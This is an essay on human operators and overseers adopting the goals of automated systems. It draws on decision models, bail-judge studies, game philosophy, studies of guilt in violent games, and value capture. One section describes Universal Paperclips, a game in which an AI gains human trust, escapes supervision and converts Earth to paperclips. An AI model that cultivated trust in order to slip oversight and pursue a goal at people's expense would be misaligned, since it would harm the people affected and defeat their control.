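# How people come to adopt the goals of automated systems they monitor or operate

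## What it means to take on a system's goal

Many people start automated systems, act on their output, or watch them in case something goes wrong. As they work, they see what the system is meant to achieve, in the form of a score, a target or a forecast. Social psychologists, economists and human-factors researchers have each studied part of how this affects people's judgement, usually while investigating a different question.

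For example, a night manager at a parcel warehouse might oversee software that controls the speed of the sorting line, with a screen that shows parcels per hour. Several times a night, the software proposes a faster setting, which the manager approves or refuses. A faster line moves more parcels but also strains the backs and wrists of the people who lift them, which the screen doesn't show. The manager refuses most of these proposals in the first month but approves most of them a year later. The manager may have adopted parcels per hour as a personal goal, may simply have learned that the faster settings hurt fewer people than expected, or may have a bonus that depends on the figure.

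The manager is an *operator*, a person who runs an automated system or acts on its output. A safety officer whose job is to watch the same line and stop it if necessary is an *overseer*, and one person can be both. The *system's objective* is whatever its designers built it to increase, reduce or predict, which here is parcels per hour. The strained backs are a *side effect*, a consequence for people that is not included in the objective. *Goal adoption* means giving the system's objective more weight in one's own judgement than pay, orders or new information would explain. The question is whether operators and overseers do this, and whether they then care less about the side effects.

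Whether people take on a system's goal matters because many safeguards rely on a person to make the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regime relies. Yet *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that judges, physicians, caseworkers and recruiters can keep the final decision while the system reshapes the judgement behind it. If overseers have adopted the system's goal, their right to say no is a weaker safeguard.

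### A rule for the manager's decision

Suppose the manager approves a proposal whenever

g·G + s > h·p·H

G is the gain on the system's objective. H is the harm to people if it occurs, and p is the manager's estimate of its probability. The weights g and h express how much the manager cares about the gain and the harm. The last term, s, is what the manager personally gets for approving, such as a bonus, a supervisor's goodwill or cover from blame. Managers don't actually do this calculation, but the rule is useful because it separates factors that a log of approvals doesn't distinguish.

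Put G at 100 and H at 1,200 on some common scale, with p at 0.10, both weights at 1 and s at 0. The gain counts for 100 and the expected harm for 120, so the manager refuses. Any of these changes turns the refusal into an approval:

- p falls to 0.08, and the expected harm drops to 96. This is *belief change*: deciding differently because one's estimate of the facts has changed.
- h falls to 0.8, and the harm again counts for 96. This is *weight change*: deciding differently on the same estimate of the facts, because one consideration now counts for more relative to another.
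- s rises to 25, and the left-hand side comes to 125 against 120. This is *compliance*: acting on an objective because of orders, pay or fear of punishment, without holding it.

The log records the same approval in each case, but only the manager whose weights have changed has adopted the system's goal. If the true value of p is 0.08, the manager with the lower p may even have become better at the job.

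A rise in g to 1.25 would have had the same effect as the fall in h, because when s is zero only the ratio of the two weights matters. So we cannot tell from approvals alone whether a manager has come to value parcels more or people less. To find out, we would need a third good for comparison, such as overtime pay. If the manager would still give up as much overtime pay as before to spare a worker an injury, then h has stayed the same and g has risen.

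Weight change and compliance also look alike in this example, but they part company when the stakes grow. Multiply both G and H by ten and leave everything else alone. The manager with the bonus now compares 1,025 with 1,200 and refuses, since a fixed reward of 25 has become trivial. The manager with the lower h compares 1,000 with 960 and approves. (If the bonus grows in step with output, the difference disappears, which is one reason why commissions are hard to study.)

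Economists have developed closely related rules. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant. Jailing someone harmless carries a loss of c₁, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear carries a loss of c₂. The judge therefore releases the defendant whenever the probability of offending or failing to appear is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). With losses of 1 and 4, that threshold is 0.20. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty for being wrong against the algorithm's advice. If the algorithm recommends jail and the penalty is 1, the threshold drops to 1/6, about 0.17. If it recommends release and the same penalty applies to jailing someone harmless, the threshold rises to 2/6, about 0.33. The advice shifts the threshold in addition to any effect it has on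 the judge's estimate of the risk. McLaughlin and Spiess justify the penalty partly by fear of audits and backlash, which is compliance in the terms used here, and partly by loss aversion, where the judge feels a loss relative to the recommendation. Loss aversion is closer to a change in what the judge cares about.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in an algorithm's advice that left its predictions the same. Bail judges in Kentucky could already hear by telephone whether the algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, which judges could override with a few words, such as "flight risk". The recommendation contained no new information about risk, so it should have had no effect if it worked only by changing judges'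 beliefs. But lenient decisions in marginal cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent, even after Albright allowed for the roughly one case in five in which judges had not been using the risk level before the law.

Albright interprets this as relief from blame, because a judge who followed the state's advice is held less responsible if a released defendant offends. That would be a change in s, but the numbers are also consistent with a change in weights. About 90 per cent of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, whereas judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent. The law therefore implied a definite view of how much detention is worth avoiding, and some judges may have come to share it. Albright's model sets beliefs against reputational costs and does not allow for that possibility.

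### Four tests

Beliefs, rewards and weights respond differently when circumstances change, so four tests derived from the rule could settle such a case: correcting the belief, removing the incentive, asking for a judgement outside the role, and looking again later. Suppose a researcher applies them in that order to the three managers in the worked example, keeping the true probability, 0.10, in view from the start.

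| What moved | Manager learns that p is 0.10 | Employer also withdraws the bonus | Manager judges the same case at a warehouse elsewhere | Manager judges it again a year after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (p = 0.08) | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Reward (s = 25) | approves | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Weight (h = 0.8) | approves | approves | approves, unless the weight belongs to the role | approves, if the weight has lasted |

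If the manager still approves after learning the actual risk and losing the bonus, neither a misjudged risk nor the bonus can be the reason. Asking the manager outside the role shows how widely the new weight on the system's goal applies, and checking again later shows how long it lasts.

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) looks back on a model of social influence that distinguishes compliance, identification and internalisation. People who comply want a reward or someone's approval, and their behaviour lasts while that person can observe it. People who identify want to maintain a relationship or role that is part of how they define themselves, and they act accordingly whenever the role is on their mind, whether or not anyone is watching. People who internalise a new behaviour find that it fits their own values, and they show it wherever those values are relevant. In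 an experiment that Kelman published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews on an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation decision. The speaker came across as powerful (able to reward and punish), attractive, credible or none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires, one when the speaker was salient and could see their answers, one when the speaker was salient but could not see them, and one when neither was the case. Opinions adopted from the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, those from the attractive speaker depended on salience, and those from the credible speaker depended on neither.

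Identification makes it necessary to test for the goal outside the role. A manager can sincerely care about parcels per hour at work, even with no bonus at stake and no supervisor watching, and still think differently about the measure at home.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. This is a clear example of compliance, because the change in behavior ended when the incentive did.

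Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, found that taking away a bonus only partly removed its effect on advisers. In their experiment, advisers recommended one of three gambles to a client who did not know the odds. One gamble was so risky that few people should want it, and some advisers received a small bonus for recommending it. More than half of them did so, compared with almost none in the control group. The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, without a bonus. Slightly under ten per cent of the control group took the risky one, and the advisers who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to. When the advisers advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30 per cent of those who had previously been offered one recommended the risky gamble, while the control group almost never did.

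The advisers knew the possible earnings and the probabilities, so a simple factual mistake is unlikely to explain the effect, which also carried over to a choice outside the advising role. This looks like weight change. Chen and Gesche argue that advisers come to see the risky gamble as better to protect their self-image, because choosing differently now would mean admitting that the bonus had swayed their earlier advice. On that account, self-respect has replaced the bonus as their incentive. The experiment followed the advisers only as far as the second client, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

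Incentives can also affect the other terms of the rule. In *Bribing the Self*, advisers again earned a commission that depended on which of two investments they recommended. Those who learned of the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it after forming a private view. Learning early affected both their beliefs about the investments and their preferences between them. An s that is known early enough can therefore lower p and shift the weights too. A warehouse manager who sees the output figure before thinking about the strain on workers' backs is in the same position as the advisers who learned early, and a researcher who only subtracts the bonus will miss part of its effect.

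A manager who never notices a harm makes the same decisions as one who gives it no weight (p = 0), so the approvals look callous when the manager is only uninformed. Managers therefore need to be reminded of the harm and given the facts before anyone judges how much weight they give it. Also, people who never cared much about strained backs may be more likely to take the job and stay in it. Without a measurement from before they started, or a comparison group like Chen and Gesche's, low concern among experienced operators is no evidence that the work lowered it.

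### Automation bias and loyalty

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a related and well-studied problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people both to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. One way to measure it is to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, adopts this measure from earlier work.

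In the decision rule, automation bias is an error in p, the manager's estimate of the risk. For example, a manager might accept the warehouse software's low rating for the risk of strain even though two people have complained of pain. Showing the manager that the rating is wrong should fix the problem. But a manager who has adopted the software's goal can question the rating, estimate the risk correctly and still approve the faster line. If the software wrongly reports a high risk of injury, the manager with automation bias slows the line, while the manager who has adopted the goal looks for a reason to keep it running.

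Regulation has so far addressed only automation bias. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, requires overseers to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". An overseer who checks every output carefully but has come to care less about injuries would still satisfy that clause.

Loyalty to an employer is harder to distinguish from adopting a system's goal, because the employer usually wants what the system is meant to deliver. Organisational researchers call wrongdoing on an employer's behalf unethical pro-organisational behaviour. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reports that this research has mostly assumed that people act for the good of an employer they identify with, although recent evidence gives self-interest a larger role. Neither loyalty nor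 self-interest is the same as adopting the system's goal. A loyal manager, for example, cares about parcels per hour only as long as they serve the firm.

A case where raising the parcel count would hurt the firm can show whether a manager cares about the firm or the count itself. Suppose running the line flat out tonight might raise the count but wreck a motor that costs more to repair than the extra parcels earn. A manager loyal to the firm would refuse, so one who approves, knowing what the repair would cost and with no bonus at stake, cares about the count itself.

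### Degrees of adoption

Self-determination theory, a leading psychological account of motivation, treats ownership of a goal as a continuum, whereas the discussion so far has treated a goal as either the manager's own or not. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) defines internalisation as taking in a behaviour that outside pressure first regulated, so that the person comes to regulate it from within. It distinguishes this from identification with a person or group, including the kind Kelman describes, because people internalise the value of an activity.

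The theory places four steps between having no motivation and doing something for enjoyment. Under *external* regulation, the manager keeps the figure up to earn the bonus or avoid a reprimand. Under *introjected* regulation, the manager keeps it up because a poor night feels like a personal failure. Under *identified* regulation, the manager thinks it important that parcels arrive on time. Under *integrated* regulation, getting them out is part of the manager's identity.

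Introjection falls between external regulation, which is compliance, and identified regulation, which is a change in g. Pride and shame work like an s, but no employer supplies them, so they remain when the bonus is withdrawn. Goal adoption, as defined earlier, begins here because pay, orders and information no longer explain the behaviour, though it is a thin form of adoption that the manager might be glad to lose. Enjoyment is different again, since someone can love running a fast line and have no view on whether the parcels matter.

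The steps predict different levels of performance and well-being at work. In the meta-analyses that Gagné and colleagues summarise, external regulation has a negligible effect on performance and harms well-being. Introjection improves performance but also harms well-being. Identified regulation explains performance better than enjoyment does, which they take as support for promoting identified regulation in the workplace. Integrated regulation has proved hard to measure separately from the types next to it on the scale, so the top step is less well established than the four-step diagram suggests.

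An employer who follows that advice is encouraging goal adoption, which is often fine. A nurse who thinks hand-washing is important is better than one who washes only when observed. But these analyses cover only the workers' own performance and well-being, not harm to anyone else, so we cannot tell from them whether a manager who comes to value punctual deliveries also starts to give less weight to back injuries. Under the rule, g can rise while h stays the same. The manager would then accept more injuries for the sake of deliveries, but be just as willing as before to prevent them at personal cost.

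### Two hard cases

A worker who hits every target but resents it looks the same in the log as an enthusiastic one. By the tests, this is compliance, because the behaviour stops when the target is removed. It is less clear whether resentment keeps a person from adopting the target over the years. In Kelman's doctoral research, seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their views and then wrote essays of their own. Strong instructions and an attractive, assured reward produced the most essays in agreement with the talk but the least change of mind on a later questionnaire, so the pressure seems to have hindered persuasion. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, by contrast, a payment changed what advisers later chose for themselves. The results may be compatible. The advisers' bonus was small, perhaps too small to serve as an excuse, while a pupil under heavy pressure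 could attribute the essay to the pressure. If this is right, a closely policed worker with a large bonus is less likely to take on the target than a lightly nudged one. Neither experiment tested that comparison, and writing an essay about comic books is very different from working night shifts for a year.

The opposite case is a player who pursues a goal wholeheartedly during a game and drops it an hour later, as people often do. No one pays the player, and the player has no false belief about what a captured piece is worth. Correcting beliefs and removing incentives would therefore change nothing, which suggests that the player has adopted the goal. But if asked outside the game, or the next morning, the player would show no sign of holding it. The closest match is Kelman's concept of identification, a commitment that is active only when the role is salient, although a game needs no admired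 person behind the role.

The term goal adoption also covers temporary weights, such as those of operators who care about the figure only during their shift. The warehouse manager makes all of the night's approvals during the shift, so the weight has already set the speed of the line by the time it lapses at six in the morning.

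## Goals taken on for the length of a game

In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) argues that people have a general ability to take up a goal for the sake of an activity and then put it down. His example is a board game won by whoever collects the most green tokens. The players don't care about the tokens before the game starts. Over the next two hours, they can become anxious about having too few, and afterwards they pack the tokens away and forget about them.

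Nguyen builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there, so the runner can't value just being at the finish line. Nguyen therefore distinguishes the goal of a game, which players aim at while they play, from their purpose in playing it, such as exercise or fun. A professional poker player who wants to win for the money is engaged in what Nguyen calls *achievement play*. In *striving play*, people take on the wish to win because they want the struggle.

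Nguyen's evidence that striving play exists comes mostly from everyday examples. Nguyen tries hard to win at racquetball against a spouse of similar skill, but would turn down free lessons because pulling far ahead would spoil the matches. Someone who only wanted to win would take the lessons. In Twister, the funniest moment is when everyone falls over, but it is funny only if they were really trying to stay up.

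A striving player also has to lose sight of the purpose of playing for a while. Otherwise it would make sense to put off winning to prolong the fun. One ten-year-old did this at Monopoly, slipping his father extra cash whenever his father was about to lose, so that he could keep beating him. Most people don't play like that. Nguyen concludes that winning has to feel like an end in itself while the game lasts, even though the player can drop that goal afterwards, and calls such a goal a *disposable end*.

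Players adopt the game's goal, if only for an evening. The weight they put on green tokens, g in the warehouse manager's rule, goes from zero to something large in the time it takes to read a rulebook. But Nguyen thinks games are unusual in this respect, because our ordinary values are stubborn and changing the central ones would take significant time and effort. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to adopt a target at work as quickly as a game's goal, or to drop it as easily. Nguyen worries that players will come to expect all values to be as clear as a score, which would make them more susceptible to value capture.

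Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, doubts that players keep their goals in a game so separate from their other goals. In Camp's experience, even absorbed players pay attention to their friends' feelings and choose their moves accordingly. Some philosophers would say that a striving player only pretends to care about winning, much as a theatregoer's heart races without any belief in the danger on stage. Camp thinks the dispute over this view has reached a stalemate, since both sides agree about how players feel and behave during the game. Camp rejects their shared assumption that motives inside the game stay separate from motives outside it.

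Habits can also carry over from a game into the rest of life. A parent who plays Monopoly only to placate a child might become quicker to notice other people's financial weaknesses. If the same thing happens at work, an operator could drop the target at the end of the shift but keep the pattern of attention that went with it. However, Camp and Nguyen both argue from examples and introspection, and neither measured players before and after.

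### Universal Paperclips

The game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game, in October 2017. It is an incremental game, or clicker, in which a number rises with little effort and the player spends some of it to make it rise faster. The player acts as an AI whose job is to make paperclips. Lantz took the theme from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

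In an email quoted in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Lantz said the theme appeals because such games let players feel what it is like to be "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". Lantz added that the goal-seeking part of the mind can be a wonderful place to be "at least for a little while", which fits Nguyen's idea of a disposable end.

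*The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) follows the game from the first click to the last. At the start, the screen shows zero paperclips and a button that makes one. Each clip uses an inch of wire, and wire costs money, so the player sets a price and sells the clips. How fast they sell depends on the price and on a percentage called Public Demand. After a hundred clicks, the player can buy machines that make clips automatically. After two thousand clips, a message about "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification" gives the first strong hint that the player is a computer under human supervision.

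In this first stage, people appear on the screen as two numbers. Public Demand reflects their appetite for paperclips, and Trust limits how much processing power they will grant the machine. The player can cure cancer and solve global warming, and does so to raise Trust. The stage ends when the player releases the HypnoDrones, a fleet of flying "brand ambassadors", and all of Earth's resources become available for making clips. After that, Schmalzer writes, humanity no longer figures in the machine's equations.

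Schmalzer finds it unclear what has happened to the people, because the screen displays only what is useful for making paperclips. A critic for VICE assumes the player has turned them into paperclips, along with everything else on the planet. The critic also wonders what a world with a Public Demand of 30,000 per cent would look like, and whether its whole economy would depend on paperclips.

In Universal Paperclips, a player may stop thinking about people well before the drones fly. The game lists a cure for cancer as an upgrade alongside a catchy jingle, so the player values it for what it yields in the game. The screen constantly updates the gain but never shows the harm, so a player who continues may never have thought about the fictional humans.

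In the second stage, the player turns the Earth's matter into paperclips. In the third, the player sends self-copying probes into space and watches the percentage of the universe explored, which stays at zero for hours before it starts to climb. A small fraction of the probes undergo "value drift", in which they stop caring about paperclips, and the player has to defeat them. Near the end, their leader offers the player exile in a new world. If the player accepts, the game restarts with a small bonus. If not, the player finishes by dismantling the machine itself, part by part, and pressing the original button to make the last few clips. The final count is thirty septendecillion, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

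The VICE critic felt slightly scared during the conquest and cackled at its audacity. The critic felt fear and grief later, while dismantling the machine's own drones and factories, and a rush of guilt at using up the last inches of wire too quickly. This is one account, from a player who writes about games for a living, but its strongest feelings concern the loss of the machine and the end of the task, long after humanity had disappeared from the screen.

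Schmalzer argues that the design of *Universal Paperclips* teaches players to "think like a computer", a phrase borrowed from the critic Ted Friedman. All video games do this to some extent, because a player has to learn what the program will and won't allow. Most games hide the computation behind a story about, say, a plumber or a soldier. In *Universal Paperclips* the story is itself about a computer, so the player and the fictional machine follow the same instruction to make paperclips and see the same figures.

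Schmalzer then qualifies the argument by pointing out that a computer has no use for a screen, a mouse or a button with words on it. These exist because humans need them, and using them keeps reminding players that the machine's workings are out of reach. Players get a sense of how the machine operates without occupying its point of view, and they may end up reflecting on their dependence on computers. That would be close to the opposite of adopting the machine's goal, since a player who stops to reflect already has some distance from that goal.

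Schmalzer's evidence is the game itself, some theory, and the headlines of reviews that call the game addictive. Lantz describes what the game should do to people. A designer and two critics agree on what it feels like to play, but nobody in this discussion asked a sample of players how much they cared about paperclips, or about people, before and after playing.

### The machine zone

Schmalzer explains the pull of such games by drawing on a study of slot machines by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll. Gamblers told Schüll about the *machine zone*, a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade. A quick, steady rhythm of play draws them in. The machine responds so quickly that they can no longer tell whether they or the machine is in control, and some feel as if it were playing by itself while they watch.

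Schmalzer sees a similar rhythm in incremental games. The numbers rise faster and faster, so the excitement never has time to wear off. Eventually the player has little to do except watch. The count keeps growing even after the player leaves the computer, and it stays at the back of the player's mind.

Being in the machine zone is different from adopting a game's goal more deeply. Nguyen's striving player wants to succeed and struggles to do so, while a gambler who plays until the money is gone is pursuing a win badly, and may have stopped caring about anything except the next spin. The difference matters for overseers. Someone in a trance in front of a monitor could miss an injury while caring about injuries as much as ever, and a loud alarm might be enough to fix that. An alarm would do little for an overseer who had noticed the injury and thought the output justified it.

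In 2010, the game designer Ian Bogost found that people will pursue a pointless count even when its designer means it as a joke. He made *Cow Clicker* as a parody of Facebook games such as *FarmVille*, which he thought preyed on compulsive habits and made players feel obliged to come back. Players could click on a cow once every six hours, and each click added one to their count. To Bogost's surprise, more than 50,000 people played it in the first few months, many of them, according to Schmalzer, without irony.

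The number of players shows that a goal can attract people without having a point, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them cared about clicks. Some may have been in on the joke, and others may have wanted company or a brief distraction. A player who came back every six hours out of habit would look the same in Facebook's records as one who badly wanted a higher total.

### Harm in plain view

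*SimCity 3000*, a city-building game, shows players statistics on their residents' lives as well as on the size of the city. Vincent Ocasla, an architecture student from the Philippines, spent years designing a city called Magnasanti to hold as many residents as the game would allow. Published accounts put the population at about six million. They also describe heavy pollution, a lack of schools, hospitals and fire stations, and residents who rarely lived past fifty.

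Ocasla knew about these side effects. He presented Magnasanti as a criticism of planners and rulers who treat people this way, and the residents' misery was part of the message. Anyone who judged him by his moves alone would conclude that he gave no weight to human welfare. The city shows what a single-minded pursuit of growth can produce when the rules permit it, but it is poor evidence that pursuing growth made Ocasla callous.

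In Brenda Romero's board game *Train*, players load yellow pieces into railway wagons and try to move them efficiently across the board. They discover late in the game that the pieces are prisoners and the destination is a concentration camp. Camp describes the game as designed to make players feel complicit, and uses it to argue that people take some responsibility for what they do in a game, even when they are only following its rules.

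The discovery corrects the players' belief, as in the first of the four tests. Players who stop then had been pursuing the goal without knowing what it involved. Players who carry on may have become attached to it, or may think that moving wooden pieces harms nobody. People who have watched the game at exhibitions describe some players who stopped and others who kept playing to get the passengers off the trains, but these anecdotes don't show how common either reaction was.

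### Guilt in the laboratory

In related experiments, psychologists have studied why people enjoy violence in games instead of feeling bad about it. Most start from Albert Bandura's work on *moral disengagement*, his term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. People may tell themselves that the violence serves a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, blame the victims or think of them as less than human. They may also put the responsibility on an authority or a group, or ignore the consequences.

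Hartmann and Vorderer (2010), in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, tested several of these in two experiments, each with a two-by-two design. In the first, players familiar with the violent game felt less guilt and enjoyed it more. Whether the opponents looked human or deserved blame made no difference. In the second, players felt less guilty when they fought for a just cause, when they perceived less mayhem, and when they thought of the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment". Playing down the consequences of the violence had no effect on guilt.

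The just cause came from a short film about a camp where paramilitaries tortured and murdered innocent people. Some participants then played United Nations soldiers attacking the camp, and others played the paramilitaries defending it. Hartmann's interpretation of the results, in *The "Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames" Model*, is that players know the characters aren't real but intuitively respond to them as if they were alive. Harming them would therefore cause guilt, except that most games give players an excuse.

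Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, objects that players have nothing to excuse. Bandura's theory is about people who misrepresent a real wrong to themselves. In the game's story, the soldiers really are rescuing prisoners from torturers, so players who feel fine about it have kept their moral standards and applied them correctly.

This is a strong objection on the question of goal adoption. Freeing prisoners is a large benefit, so someone who weighs harm exactly as before would feel less guilt about violence that achieves it. The contrast between the two kinds of soldier therefore can't show that players cared less about their victims. The effect of familiarity is harder to explain this way, because experienced players face the same story as newcomers.

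Huang-Isherwood and Peña (2021), in *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt*, ran a similar comparison with 179 students, 85 per cent of them women, using a custom-built shooting game set in a luxury department store. The researchers randomly assigned 90 students to play a gang member who is caught stealing and shoots at police officers, and 89 to play a police officer who shoots at gang members. The students played for up to 15 minutes, then reported how often they had felt regret, felt sorry or felt they had done something wrong.

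On a guilt scale from 1 to 5, the students playing gang members averaged 2.51 and those playing police officers averaged 1.90. The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), usually considered a medium-sized effect in psychology. Both averages were below the middle of the scale, so even the students who shot police officers did not report strong guilt on average. Huang-Isherwood and Peña acknowledge that the experiment couldn't separate the effect of playing a police officer from the effect of shooting at criminals.

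They also asked whether carrying a gun makes a person feel strong and safe. On a 17-point scale, the average answer rose from 5.45 in an online questionnaire, completed on average about three weeks before the game, to 6.79 just after it. The rise did not differ significantly between the roles people played. This is one of the few signs in these studies of a game affecting a view about the world outside it. But no group played a game without guns, and the researchers did not ask again later, so the rise may have been a brief effect of a quarter of an hour of shooting.

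In an experiment Hartmann describes, players who knew the name, job and family status of the characters they shot felt guiltier than players who shot strangers. This was particularly true of empathetic people. Like the players who shot strangers, an operator whose warehouse screen reports only parcels per hour learns nothing from it about the people affected.

Playing the villain can also make people more alert to morality. According to The Psychologist's account of *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues, 2014), people who spent ten minutes playing a terrorist who killed civilians felt guiltier than those who played a UN soldier, and reported that fairness and care for others were more on their minds afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that taking on a harmful role simply reduces people's concern for its victims.

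In a follow-up by Grizzard and others, *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* (2017), participants played the same violent game on four days, as either a UN soldier or a terrorist. On the fifth day they all played a terrorist in a game that was new to them. The original game caused less guilt as the days went by. Those who had played it as a terrorist also felt less guilty in the new game than those who had played it as a UN soldier.

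Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to what might happen to an operator who approves a harmful setting night after night. Guilt faded while the facts of the story stayed the same, as would happen if h, the weight on harm, fell. But players may also respond less and less to the characters as if they were alive because they have learned, correctly, that nobody gets hurt. The guilt would then fade because of a change in belief, which an operator whose decisions injure real people would have no reason to make.

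If the fading reflected a general loss of concern, players should also show less concern for real people. Lengersdorff et al. looked for this in an experiment on the longer-term effects of violent games. They wanted to avoid two problems with earlier studies, which often tested people immediately after playing or compared gamers with non-gamers, who may have differed from the start. One group tried to kill as many characters as possible, and another tried to photograph as many as possible. As The Debrief reported, empathy did not change noticeably in either group, and the researchers concluded that a few hours of violent play have no significant influence on the empathy of mentally healthy adults.

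Guilt is an indirect measure of how much people care about harm. In the department store, players had to kill their enemies to advance, so those who felt guilty acted much like those who didn't. To estimate how much players care about harm, researchers would have to let them give something up to spare a character. Hartmann summarises two studies that at least gave players a choice. In one, players mostly avoided options that violated their strongest moral concerns, and chose about evenly between options when the situation involved none of those concerns. In the other, most people who played the opening part of *Fallout 3* treated its characters much as they would treat real people. So a game's goal doesn't automatically override players' morals, at least when the rules let players act on them.

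### From the game to the shift

Players know that their victims are fictional, and the experiments suggest that this knowledge strongly affects how they feel about harming them. Telling themselves that it was "just a game" made Hartmann and Vorderer's participants feel less guilty. A warehouse manager can't honestly say the same about a worker's strained back. We should therefore expect people to accept more harm in a game than at work, and a player's willingness to destroy humanity is very weak evidence of what the same person would approve on the job.

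On the other hand, some game characters are more vivid than real victims. A character who has a face and cries out when shot gives a player more to respond to than a parcels-per-hour figure gives a manager. The manager knows the harm is real but may rarely see it. None of these experiments compared a vivid fictional victim with a real but unseen one, so we can't say which would trouble a person more.

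Most players have also chosen to play, which Suits made part of his definition of game-playing. Nguyen's players can adopt a goal so completely because they have made this choice and want the struggle that comes with it. Managers receive their targets from an employer and are paid to meet them. In Nguyen's terms, a manager with a bonus is more like the professional poker player than like friends around a board, because winning has real consequences. If such a manager pushes for speed, compliance is an obvious explanation, but it hardly explains why the friends try to win.

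The laboratory studies are a partial exception. Huang-Isherwood and Peña's students signed up for course credit without knowing the topic, and most had little experience of shooting games. Playing an assigned role for a reward is closer to doing a job than to playing for fun. The students still felt guiltier as gang members, so being told what to do did not remove the difference between the roles.

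Finally, players can quit, and even if they don't, the game ends. Nguyen's account relies on this, since a disposable end is one that people can drop without damage to their other values. A shift ends too, but the same target is there the next night, and a manager who ignores it may lose the job. The manager's change took a year, while the repeated-play experiment lasted five days. The distinction between games and work is less clear for workers who make a private game of their own output figures. They may be able to forget the score on the way home, but they still had to lift and move real parcels to reach it.

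## Measures that replace the aim they stand for

Players can stop caring about a board game's score when the game ends, but people who see a score every day have no obvious moment to stop. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends who both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's total. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just much clearer than anything they could say about either.

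Nguyen calls what happened to them *value capture*. Someone starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of one of these values, usually simplified and often a number. The person adopts that version as it stands, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. They may have agreed to this. Many people, for example, buy a Fitbit because they want the extra motivation.

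Using a number as a rough guide isn't value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and tired might aim for a daily step count and ask after a few months whether the walking has helped. If it hasn't, they try something else, so they are still judging the step count by their own idea of health. But the number can come to replace the original aim. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, and realised years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

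People can also be captured without giving up the values they profess. Nguyen describes an academic who would say throughout a long career that truth and understanding are what matter, but who judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank. Nguyen calls this *application capture* because the number now determines how the person applies the value. A warehouse manager might sincerely say that a good night is one that goes well for everybody, but judge last night by parcels per hour. A questionnaire about values would not reveal the change, so researchers would have to look at the manager's decisions.

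### Law schools and their rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law-school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on legal research, some on corporate work and some on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to read about the schools, visit them and think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, a school with an unusual mission usually dropped in them, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions and worked on raising the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates, which count most in the rankings.

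Nguyen accepts that the administrators may have been complying with incentives, since they had to chase the ranking whatever they valued. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care about the rankings, because employers look at them too. But Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and concluded that most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself. Nguyen considers this a clear case of value capture.

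The evidence is suggestive, but an applicant who writes only about rank may be thinking of jobs, or may believe that the ranking is the best available guide to teaching quality. Many applicants had no settled idea of a good legal education before they saw the rankings. Nguyen's definition includes them, because it covers people who adopt a ready-made value instead of working out their own. New operators may be in a similar position if they learn from their screens what counts as a good shift.

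Incentives explain less in another of Nguyen's cases, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it issued a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank. No money or other concrete reward depended on it, though they may have wanted the prestige.

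Some of the harm from the rankings fell on the communities that law schools stopped serving. But if the administrators were only responding to incentives, this harm doesn't show that people with captured values care less about others.

### Why clear scores attract people

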